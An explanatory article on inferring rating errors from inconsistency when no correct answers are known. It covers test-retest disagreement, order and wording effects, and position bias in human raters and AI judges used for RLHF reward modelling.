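# Rater inconsistency as evidence of error when no correct answers are known

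## How a contradiction can reveal an error without an answer key

Rater inconsistency is the tendency of people who score or compare items to contradict themselves. These raters might be doctors reading X-rays or workers comparing two answers from a chatbot. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, mentions fingerprint examiners who sometimes reach a different decision when they see the same print a second time.

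To count a rater's mistakes directly, researchers need a gold standard, an independent record of the correct answers. For an X-ray reading, a biopsy can serve as the gold standard. Many judgments have no such standard, and the rater's contradictions may be the only visible sign of error. How much error researchers can infer from them depends on their assumptions about what the rater is judging.

### How AI developers use raters' comparisons

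Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people are likely to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions. They then collect people's comparisons of its responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which rates the quality of any response with a single number. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score higher.

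In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) experiment, participants saw a query with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some developers use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Lambert notes that even then, they usually reduce the rating to a binary record of which response won.

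The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most common rule for turning these records into rewards, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the two responses the numbers r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of two points in A's favour gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If a rater compares the same two responses twice and picks A once and B once, those two verdicts, taken alone, fit best when the rewards are equal. The formula therefore treats a rater who has a clear preference but slipped once the same as a rater who finds the responses equally good.

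Such pairs are common. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they did not favour the same response both times in 24 of them (32%).

### Why there is usually no gold standard

Lambert illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. No one can look up which poem is better, as they could look up who the president of the United States is. The response a rater prefers may also be wrong, because both responses may contain mistakes and the rater then picks the less bad one. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers don't need the rater's opinion, so they ask for preferences mainly where no such check exists.

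A common substitute for an answer key is to collect several people's ratings of each item and combine them into one "gold label". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that for many items more than one rating is correct, because the criterion is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. For example, whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone makes it. When Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing an AI model to rate toxicity in place of people, the model chosen by the usual approach performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

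Combined labels are also limited when judgments are supposed to report the rater's own true preference. Other people's votes don't show what she prefers, and asking her again only produces another judgment of the kind already in doubt.

### The argument from contradiction

It is nevertheless possible to prove that some verdicts are wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. The judgments share one target.
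2. That target has a known structure. For example, it stays fixed between one asking and the next, or it does not depend on which response appears on the left, or it ranks the items from best to worst.
3. The judgments violate that structure.

It follows that at least one of the judgments is an error, in the sense that it misreports the target.

Suppose a rater says on Monday that response A is better than response B, and on Thursday that B is better than A, though her preference stayed the same all week. If she prefers A, Thursday's verdict is wrong, and if she prefers B, Monday's is wrong. If she likes them equally and could have reported a tie, both are wrong. We therefore know that she made an error without knowing what she prefers. The two verdicts don't show which day's to distrust, but leaving ties aside, exactly one of them is correct.

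If she had chosen A both times, we would have learned much less, since she could have been right twice or wrong twice. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry between disagreement, which shows that two answers to a question can't both be right, and agreement, which rules out nothing. The paper also works out how much we can learn from consistency alone about a single judge who sorts ten items into two classes. Before we see the judge's answers, there are 286 possible scorecards, each giving how many items truly belong to each class and how many of those the judge got right. Learning that the judge chose one class four times and the other six times leaves 35 scorecards, which still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

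Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr argue in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that a judge's answers can be shown to contain an error even when nobody knows the true answers. If the way some questions are related means that their true answers must also be related in a certain way, and the judge's answers break that second relation, at least one of them is false. They tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, so no person could supply the correct evaluations. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning. Across 200,000 such boards, the program's evaluations of equivalent versions differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.09% of cases. At least one evaluation must have been wrong for each of those boards, about 180 in total.

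The rules of chess guarantee the structure in that experiment, but nothing comparable guarantees that a person's preference stays fixed from Monday to Thursday. This is the argument's weakest point when it is applied to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what an agent wants and how well the agent pursues it, even if we favour the simplest explanation. The rater's two verdicts fit a steady preference for A with a slip on Thursday just as well as they fit a preference that reversed on Wednesday, with both reports accurate. Calling either verdict an error requires an assumption that the verdicts don't justify.

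These assumptions, or consistency requirements, fall into three groups. First, a rater who sees the same question again should give the same answer. Second, a verdict should stay the same when the order, wording or response format changes but the content does not. Third, verdicts on several pairs should form one ranking. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C should not rank C above A, because that would create a cycle.

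A rater can meet one consistency requirement and fail another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses two separate measures for AI judges. One counts the pairs on which swapping the order of the two answers fails to reverse the judge's score. The other tests whether all of the judge's verdicts on a question fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that ignored order completely would score perfectly on the swap test but could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

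### Contradictions that need not be errors

If one of these premises is false, a contradiction isn't necessarily an error. The clearest case is when the rater has changed their mind. Lambert notes that preferences change with experience, and that labelling many examples in a row may also change them. A rater who has read fifty long-winded responses since Monday may have come to prefer the shorter response by Thursday.

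A rater may also have no preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater probably had no settled opinion of the exchange, in which case the scores could not have misreported one. A form can also produce contradictions by making raters choose one answer when they find two reasonable, since they can choose differently on each occasion while paying full attention. Guerdan and colleagues separate these cases from lapses of attention. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, so that researchers can see whether the underlying opinion changed.

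Disagreement between raters needs the most care, because the same counts can imply many errors or none. One of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot responses. The human experts who built the collection, voting together, preferred the second model's response 10 times. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred it 18 times, so the two must have differed on at least eight pairs. They made at least eight errors between them if each pair has one right verdict, but the counts do not establish any error if the verdicts only express different tastes.

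The assumption that raters are aiming at the same answer is easy to defend when they judge facts. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony observes that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. He adds that variability between judges is sometimes harmless or even welcome, and uses "noise" only for the unwanted kind. If two people prefer different poems, neither has to be wrong, so for preferences a contradiction is the strongest evidence of error when both verdicts come from the same rater.

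### Noise and systematic error

Even where every premise holds, contradictions expose only some of the errors. Suppose a rater scores responses from 0 to 100, and write each score as

score = target + systematic error + noise

Systematic error recurs in the same direction each time a rater answers, while noise varies between occasions. JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, makes the same distinction. It describes random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, equal to the total error minus the systematic error.

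Suppose a rater scores the same response twice. Her true opinion of it is 60, she always adds 15 points for length, and her noise is +4 on the first day and −6 on the second, so her scores are 79 and 69. The 10-point difference comes entirely from noise. Her true opinion cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so nobody needs to know it. The 15 points also cancel out, so repeated scoring can't reveal them, and a rater with a large systematic error and no noise would appear to make no errors. If the noise on the two days is independent and equally variable, the variance of the difference is twice the variance of the noise. An investigator can therefore estimate how noisy a rater is from repeated scores alone, provided that her opinion and systematic error stay the same.

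Kahneman and colleagues compare checking raters' consistency without an answer key to looking at a shooting target from behind. The holes show how widely the shots scattered, but without seeing the bull's-eye, nobody can tell whether a tight cluster landed in the right place.

### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished correspondence, the accuracy of a judgment about the world, from coherence, the internal consistency of a person's judgments. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's remark about coherence research that "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact". Hammond used the distinction to explain a long dispute in his field. Researchers who test people against logic and probability theory tend to find them incompetent, while those who test how well people predict real events tend to find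 them capable.

When a rater's judgments contradict one another (a failure of coherence), at least one of them must not match the correct answers (a failure of correspondence). This follows only if the correct answers are themselves consistent. Judgments that are consistent with one another can still all be wrong.

Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, argues that "coherence" and "correspondence" have each taken on too many meanings. Hammond used "coherence" to mean the fit between a person's own judgments. Later authors have used it to mean agreement with a formal model, and some have included a willingness to trade every attribute against every other. A rater who looks only at factual accuracy and ignores style would fail that last test without contradicting herself. The meaning of "correspondence" has also widened, from accuracy to speed,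 economy of effort and even evolutionary fitness. Polonioli would drop both terms and ask instead whether people follow the rules of rationality and whether they achieve their goals.

His criticism of the wider uses seems right, which is a reason to use the terms narrowly when discussing raters. Coherence is then the fit among one rater's verdicts, and correspondence is the match between a verdict and its target. The biologist Jeffrey Stevens, in a passage Polonioli cites, raises a harder objection, which is that preferences have no correspondence criterion at all. A belief can be true of the world, but liking one poem more than another is neither true nor false. Ratings can still be wrong, however, because a verdict is a report of a preference. A rater who likes A more but clicks B has given a false report.

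## Different answers to the same question on two occasions

The most direct way to look for false reports is to ask a rater the same question twice. Test-retest disagreement, d, is the share of repeated questions that a rater answers differently the second time. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, d was 0.32. The number of errors this implies depends on other facts about the raters.

### From disagreement to an error rate

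Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of which matches the rater's true preference, and that preference stays fixed. As in the Monday and Thursday example, two different answers then contain exactly one error, while two matching answers contain none or two. Let w be the share of repeated questions on which both are wrong. Her average error rate over all answers is then

error rate = d/2 + w

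Nobody can observe w without an answer key, but it must lie between 0 and 1 − d, the share of questions she answered the same way both times. The error rate therefore lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2. With d = 0.32, between 16% and 84% of her answers were errors.

To get a single figure, researchers usually add two assumptions. Every answer has the same probability e of being wrong, and an error on the first occasion makes an error on the second neither more nor less likely. The rater can then change her answer by being right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so

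d = 2e(1 − e)

For d = 0.32 this has two solutions, e = 0.20 and e = 0.80, so a rater who is wrong 20% of the time contradicts herself as often as one who is wrong 80% of the time. Choosing 0.20 means assuming that she is right more often than not, which seems safe for most people reporting their own preferences. Independent errors cannot raise d above one half, so if a rater changes well over half of her answers in a large sample, at least one of the assumptions is false.

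The simple formula assumes that all questions have the same error rate. When error rates vary, it underestimates the average, provided that the average is below one half. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes inserting duplicate comparisons into the work of RLHF raters and using their self-agreement to judge how diligent they are. In its model, a rater considers some questions carefully and answers the others by flipping a coin. If her careful answers are always correct, she contradicts herself only on the coin flips, and on half of those. A d of 0.32 then means that she guessed on 64% of the questions and got half of those wrong, so her error rate is 0.32 instead of the 0.20 given by the simple formula.

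Liu and colleagues prefer duplicates to expert checks because an expert may legitimately have different preferences from the rater. They also calculate that, even in a best case for the expert, it would take 100 to 500 checked answers to assess one rater reliably on three of the four datasets they examined. But they allow for careful raters to waver too, so a rater who was careful throughout but often wavered could also produce 68% agreement. The duplicates therefore measure diligence only if careful raters seldom waver, which Liu and colleagues consider natural to expect.

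### Separating true preferences from slips

When many people answer the same question, they may also differ in what they truly prefer. Psychologists who study choices between gambles use a true-and-error model to separate these differences from mistakes. For a question with answers A and B, let p be the share of people who truly prefer A. Let e be the probability that one of them answers B by mistake, and f the probability that someone who truly prefers B answers A by mistake. The share of people who answer A is then

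P(A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f

If 75% of people answer A, it could be that everyone prefers A and errs a quarter of the time. It could also be that 75% prefer A and nobody errs. Asking once cannot separate these explanations, but asking again can. Suppose that 100 people answer twice, with these results:

| First answer | Second answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 65 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
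| B | B | 15 |

People answered the same question on two occasions. On each occasion 75% chose A, and 20% switched answers between the two. If nobody had made mistakes, nobody would have switched. The results also don't fit the explanation that everyone preferred A and independently erred a quarter of the time. In that case, about 38% would have switched and only about 6% would have chosen B twice, compared with the 15% who did.

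If the two error rates are equal, the model has a single solution. The switches give 2e(1 − e) = 0.20, so e = 0.113. Putting this into the first equation gives p = 0.82. The true majority for A is larger than the 75% who chose it, because equal error rates move more people out of the larger group than into it.

There is often no good reason to think the error rates are equal. If A makes a better first impression, for example, people who truly prefer B may err more often. Once e and f can differ, many solutions fit the same counts perfectly. The true share could be 0.65, with e = 0.03 and f = 0.35, or 0.85, with e = 0.13 and f = 0.05, or anything in between with suitable error rates. The repeated question still rules out a unanimous preference for A, but it no longer gives a single figure for the share of people who prefer A or for the error rates.

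Either version of the model makes one prediction that researchers can check, that as many people should switch from A to B as from B to A. If 5 people had switched one way and 20 the other, the likely explanation would be that preferences had changed or that the first answer had influenced the second. To make such shifts less likely, researchers usually repeat the question within one short session, with other questions in between. They also use an extended version of the model to study cycles.

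### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people some of the same moral questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional kidney patients, listing features such as the years of life each would gain from a transplant and how many dependents each had. Participants chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 of these choices, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

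Participants hardly ever changed their answers on the uncontroversial choices, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient and average stability was 99% or higher. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on choices that divided the participants, although the averages they list for individual questions fall between 10 and 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions.

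These percentages measure stability rather than d. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of occasions on which a participant chose the patient she chose most often. Someone who chooses the same patient on eight occasions out of ten is 80% stable. Her ten answers form 45 pairs, and the two answers differ in 16 of them, so her d is 0.36. On the least stable question in the second study, average stability was 85.8%, and d was roughly 0.2 after allowing for how much participants varied around that average. Even a person who chose by flipping a coin on each of ten occasions would be about 62% stable on average, because one patient usually comes up more often by chance.

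If a participant's preference stayed fixed for the two weeks, either all of her majority answers were wrong or all of her minority answers were. Her error rate was therefore at least the share of minority answers. With only two answers per question, this share averages d/2, the lower bound derived above.

Close calls seem to explain more of the switching than carelessness does. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were by that person's own standards. On the controversial questions, people whose standards separated the patients more clearly were more stable (a rank correlation of 0.54). People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one question, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. Mis-clicks were probably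 rare. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The researchers did not vary difficulty separately, so these findings are correlations.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests the same for AI responses. Three days later, participants favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments.

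The retest is too small to support firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 0.23 to 0.43, which corresponds to error rates from 0.13 to 0.32 under the simple formula. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could also be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because only ten people gave all the answers and answers from the same person may resemble one another.

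Here d also includes moves from a preference to "about the same". If the preference was fixed, at least one of the two answers was wrong, so the lower bound of d/2 still holds, but the formula for e assumes only two options. The researchers had also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially. Responses in ordinary pairs may be more similar, and people may change their minds about them more often.

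On a scale with several points, d counts a small change the same as a complete reversal, so the average size of the change is more informative. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated 24 of the pairs again with the responses in the opposite order. Depending on the kind of similarity, they changed between 5 and 8 of the 24 ratings (d = 0.21 to 0.33), but no rating moved by more than one point.

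### Memory, changed minds and ties

A rater who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it, even if it was wrong. This lowers d without lowering her error rate. If her error rate is 0.20 and she repeats half of her answers from memory, d falls from 0.32 to 0.16, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.09.

A rater can also repeat an error without remembering the earlier answer. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had a human annotator and OpenAI's GPT-4o each sort 339 news texts into topics twice. Self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), was 0.796 for the human and 0.934 for GPT-4o. With 17 evenly represented topics, that means the human changed roughly 19% of the labels and GPT-4o roughly 6%. If errors in the two rounds were independent, their error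 rates would be about 10% and 3%, or 13% combined. On the full set of test texts, however, GPT-4o disagreed with the human's labels about 28% of the time. If each text has one correct topic, their error rates must add up to at least 28%, so at least one of them was probably making the same mistakes both times.

A real change of mind has the opposite effect and raises d without any error. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a larger kidney-allocation study, in which 404 people each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice less often when the sessions were further apart.

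Some people seem to have changed how they decided, although the correlation between agreement and time was weak (−0.12). Random slips at a constant rate would not explain this correlation, because they would reduce agreement equally whether the sessions were one day apart or ten. Fading memory doesn't explain it well either, because most of the comparisons were new in every session.

It is less clear whether the participants' true preferences changed. Those who answered most consistently relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and saving effort, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Only the second explanation involves a change in true preferences. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, do not show why someone's answers changed, and they recommend asking people to explain their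 decisions.

AI judges offer a cleaner test, because when a model starts each run afresh, neither memory of its last verdict nor learning since then can affect the next one. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons was Alibaba's Qwen 3, which gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If each case has one right verdict, at least one of the three was wrong in the other 38.7%, so at least 12.9% of all its verdicts were errors.

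Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose one today and the other tomorrow while following the same principles. When a form has no option for a tie, such questions add to d but not to the number of errors.

The same d of 0.32 is therefore compatible with very different error rates:

| What is true of the rater | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Her preferences are fixed, and nothing else is known | 0.16 to 0.84 |
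| Her errors are independent and equally likely on every question | 0.20 |
| She flips a coin on 64% of questions and is always right on the rest | 0.32 |
| She repeats a quarter of her answers from memory, with independent errors on the rest | 0.31 |
| Her preference really reverses on 22% of questions, and she errs independently 10% of the time | 0.10 |
| She is indifferent on 64% of questions and flips a coin on those, but is always right on the rest | 0 |

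Near-ties are probably more common than exact ties. A rater who slightly prefers A but chooses B has made an error, but it matters little to her because she likes the two almost equally. If most switching happens on close calls, a count of errors exaggerates how much they matter to the rater. The errors may still matter to other people. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients are not indifferent about who gets the kidney. They also note that close calls are the most informative about where a person's preference shifts from one option to the other, so a developer who discards the unstable answers loses some of the most useful ones.

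### Changing an answer on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), with 80 students who chose between lotteries for real money. In one of the harder questions, one lottery paid 38 tokens with a probability of three quarters and 77 otherwise, while the other paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. The experimenters paid each student for only one choice, selected at random.

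In the first part, each question appeared three times in identical form. The repeats were far apart and the experimenters did not announce them. 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. In a later part, the experimenters told students that each question would appear three times in a row. This left little room for forgetting or a change of mood, but 71% still gave different answers to at least one question.

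Those percentages count people who switched at least once, so they are much higher than d. When the repeats were far apart, between 39% and 51% of students switched on each of the four hard questions. A student who switched gave one answer twice and the other once, so two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. d is therefore two thirds of the share who switched, or 0.26 to 0.34, close to the 0.32 for AI responses. With announced repeats, d is 0.22 to 0.32. Students rarely switched when one lottery was clearly better.

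Of those who switched during the announced repeats, 79% later said they had done so on purpose, often to spread their bets. On one presentation of each question, students could pay one token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin to choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who is merely indifferent between the lotteries has no reason to pay for this, since choosing either one is free.

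Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. When the repeats were spaced out, students changed their answers at least once on 38% of hard questions and 34% of easy ones. When the repeats were announced and came in a row, the figures were 27% and 20%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the decline to less inattention, and most of the remaining switching to deliberate choice. But part of the decline occurred because students saw each question four times in the spaced phase and only three times in the other, so they had fewer chances to switch. The easy questions also produced much more switching than in the original experiment, which makes it harder to say that people vary their answers only when neither option is clearly better.

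Agranov and Ortoleva's test assumes that a person's tastes do not change in the seconds between two identical questions, and they acknowledge that a theory allowing such changes could explain the same data. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they accept that preferences vary and that people make mistakes, and present deliberate randomisation as an additional cause of inconsistent answers. They also cite evidence from German university admissions, where applicants had to submit several rankings of the places they wanted and only one ranking would count. Of these applicants, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted one another although they had no strategic reason to.

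Deliberate variation is a serious problem for inferring errors from d. Suppose a person wants to choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and does so. Two of her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, the same as for a person who always prefers A but chooses B by mistake 20% of the time. The first person's answers contain no errors, because she wants a mixture, which no single answer could report.

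It is uncertain how often people who rate AI responses do this. Students choosing between gambles can reduce their risk by mixing their answers, while a rater usually gains nothing by approving a different response the second time. But Agranov and Ortoleva also found the behaviour in two short experiments without gambles. When they asked the same question three times in a row, 34% of people varied their answers about whether to receive money sooner or later, and 42% varied their answers about how to divide money between participants. A similar test for raters would announce the repeats, allow ties, and ask those who still switched whether they had meant to.

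## Verdicts that change with order, wording or response format

Researchers can repeat a question exactly or with a change that should not matter, such as swapping the left and right responses. Expecting the same verdict after a change assumes more than expecting it after exact repetition, because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Few people would object to treating left and right as irrelevant, but it is harder to be sure that two wordings ask the same thing, or that choosing between options and pricing them express the same preference.

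### What swapping the order reveals

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of responses twice, once in each order, and has no option to report a tie:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response wins both times | 70 |
| Whichever response comes first wins both times | 24 |
| Whichever response comes second wins both times | 6 |

In 30 pairs, the rater chose a different winner when the order was reversed. If her preference is fixed, exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, as with exact repeats, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

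The 24-to-6 split is probably due to a position effect in favour of whichever response comes first. If she prefers A, then choosing the first response both times means she was right when A came first and wrong when it came second. Choosing the second response both times means the reverse. Noise unrelated to position would make both patterns equally likely, so it should split the 30 pairs about evenly. It would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 only about once in 700 times.

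With two more assumptions, the counts also give error rates. Let f be her error rate when the response she prefers comes first, and s her error rate when it comes second. If these rates are the same for every pair and her errors are independent, then

s(1 − f) = 0.24 and f(1 − s) = 0.06

Assuming she is right more often than not, her error rate is about 0.08 when her preferred response comes first (f) and about 0.26, or about three times as high, when it comes second (s).

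### Why the same order must also be repeated

Swapping the order accounts for only about three of the 30 changes. With these error rates, the rater would have changed her verdict on about 27 of the 100 pairs even if the order had stayed the same. In general, the extra disagreement from swapping equals the average of (s − f)² over the pairs, so even a gap of 18 percentage points between the two error rates adds little.

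The direction of the changes is a more sensitive test of order effects when raters favour the same position on every pair. But if a rater favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others, the changes can split evenly even though order matters, and only a comparison with same-order repeats can reveal the effect. Studies that always change the order the second time cannot make this comparison. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, reordered their kidney patients, so their rates of switching include any effect of order.

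Two sources report both measurements for AI models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on multiple-choice exam questions, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model that compares statements for political science research.

| Model | Answer changed on an identical repeat | Answer changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
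| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| Model in *JEV versus LLMs* | 1.4% | 8.8% and 8.5% (two studies) |

Reordering made a clear difference for GPT-6 Luna but not for the other two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.7% of its answers after reordering, but it changed nearly as many on repeats with the order unchanged. Without those repeats, someone might have attributed the whole 6.7% to order.

By contrast, most of the model's verdict changes in *JEV versus LLMs* occurred only when the order changed. In the first study, the model leaned towards the second statement by about 3.6 points on a 100-point probability scale. In the other study, its average lean was only 0.3 points, yet it changed its verdict almost as often. Order seems to have favoured the first statement in some of that study's pairs and the second in others.

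### Order effects in people

There is less evidence about people who compare AI responses, and it suggests that order effects are small. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, people gave the same verdict in over 90% of these, and they showed no clear leaning towards either option. Noise and position together therefore changed fewer than 10% of verdicts, compared with 32% in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest. The task and the choice of pairs may matter much more than order.

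In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters slightly favored the second response in a large collection of human comparisons, preferring it in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the later response may have left a stronger impression, or that stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses. They did not swap the order of the responses within pairs, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

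The raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness. The second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, which is consistent with the second responses being better. But raters gave these scores with both responses available in the same task, so order could have affected them too.

The order of questions can also affect verdicts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen labelled 40.0% of tweets as offensive, while annotators who saw the questions in a different order labelled 33.8%. If the groups and tweets were comparable, at least 6% of the labels depended on the layout. Assuming that each tweet has one correct label, at least 3% of labels, averaged over the two versions, were wrong, even if no annotator contradicted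 herself.

### Order effects in AI judges

AI judges have shown much larger effects. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which AI models chose between a person's and an AI model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, the models chose the same position both times on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

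Żatuchin counts these items as decided by position. Some of them must be due to noise, because a judge who slips once also chooses the same position twice. But noise cannot explain the strongest leanings. One judge chose the first description 92% of the time, and another, GPT-3.5, chose it 11% of the time. In another run of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose it 49% of the time, so even a strong leaning may not last.

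Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, identify position effects by the same 50% ceiling that applies to exact repeats, since independent errors that ignore the order cannot reverse more than half of the verdicts on average. Google's Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, so noise of this kind cannot account for either result. A judge that ignored the responses completely and chose the first with probability q would reverse with probability

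q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's rate corresponds to q = 0.88. Of the other two judges, Llama 3.1 reversed on 47.3% of pairs and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Those rates are below the ceiling, so either noise or a milder position effect could explain them.

These are older models, and stronger ones generally do better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 favoured the same position after the order was swapped in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of AI responses that contain advertising, swapping changed 13.1% of GPT-5.4's overall preferences and 18.3% of Grok-4.1's when the adverts carried labels. On a question about clicking, it changed far more of their verdicts, 51.6% and 43.6% respectively. Since these judges could also report a tie, noise alone could produce a rate above 50%.

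As with exact repeats, many of the errors probably involve close calls. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the order of two responses was more likely to change GPT-4's verdict when GPT-4 gave them similar scores.

Evaluators often deal with position effects by presenting the options in both orders and combining the results. This cancels a consistent bias towards one position, but it cannot always recover the right answer. Awuni and colleagues record a tie when the two orders produce different winners, and point out that this also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair. Ok and colleagues instead combined the probabilities a model gave each answer under an order and its reverse. This stopped some answers from changing with order, but about 39% of the newly stable answers were wrong.

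Balancing the order does not always bring AI judges into closer agreement with people. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which a marking guide lists the scores. They had six AI judges score each text ten times, either with the scores always listed in the same order or with each score appearing equally often in every position.

Balancing the order of the scores clearly improved the match with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, mostly for judges with strong position effects. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which favoured the first score listed, balancing raised the correlation with human ratings of news summaries by 0.083. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose choices were spread nearly evenly across positions, the correlation rose by 0.018. Random orders worked about as well as exact balancing.

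### Different wordings of the same question

Changes of wording are harder to interpret, because the two versions may not mean the same thing. *Annotation Sensitivity* gives a classic example from survey research: people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Someone who says no to both has contradicted herself, because the government allows whatever it doesn't forbid. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones, which is a reason to expect framing effects when people rate AI responses.

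AI judges are also sensitive to wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models the same pairs of responses with two sets of instructions that were meant to be equivalent. In 25% of the cases tested, the response that won most of the 20 trials differed between the two sets of instructions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a judge that is close to evenly split can produce different majorities in two sets of 20 trials.

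Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. They used a computer measure of similarity to find seven pairs of requests that the same people had rated. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent and judged one request to be more harmful in each of the other four.

In 281 cases, one person rated both requests in an equivalent pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. If both requests deserve the same score, a gap of more than 30 points means that at least one score is off by more than 15. On the four unequal pairs, the scores differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction in 7.9% of 392 cases.

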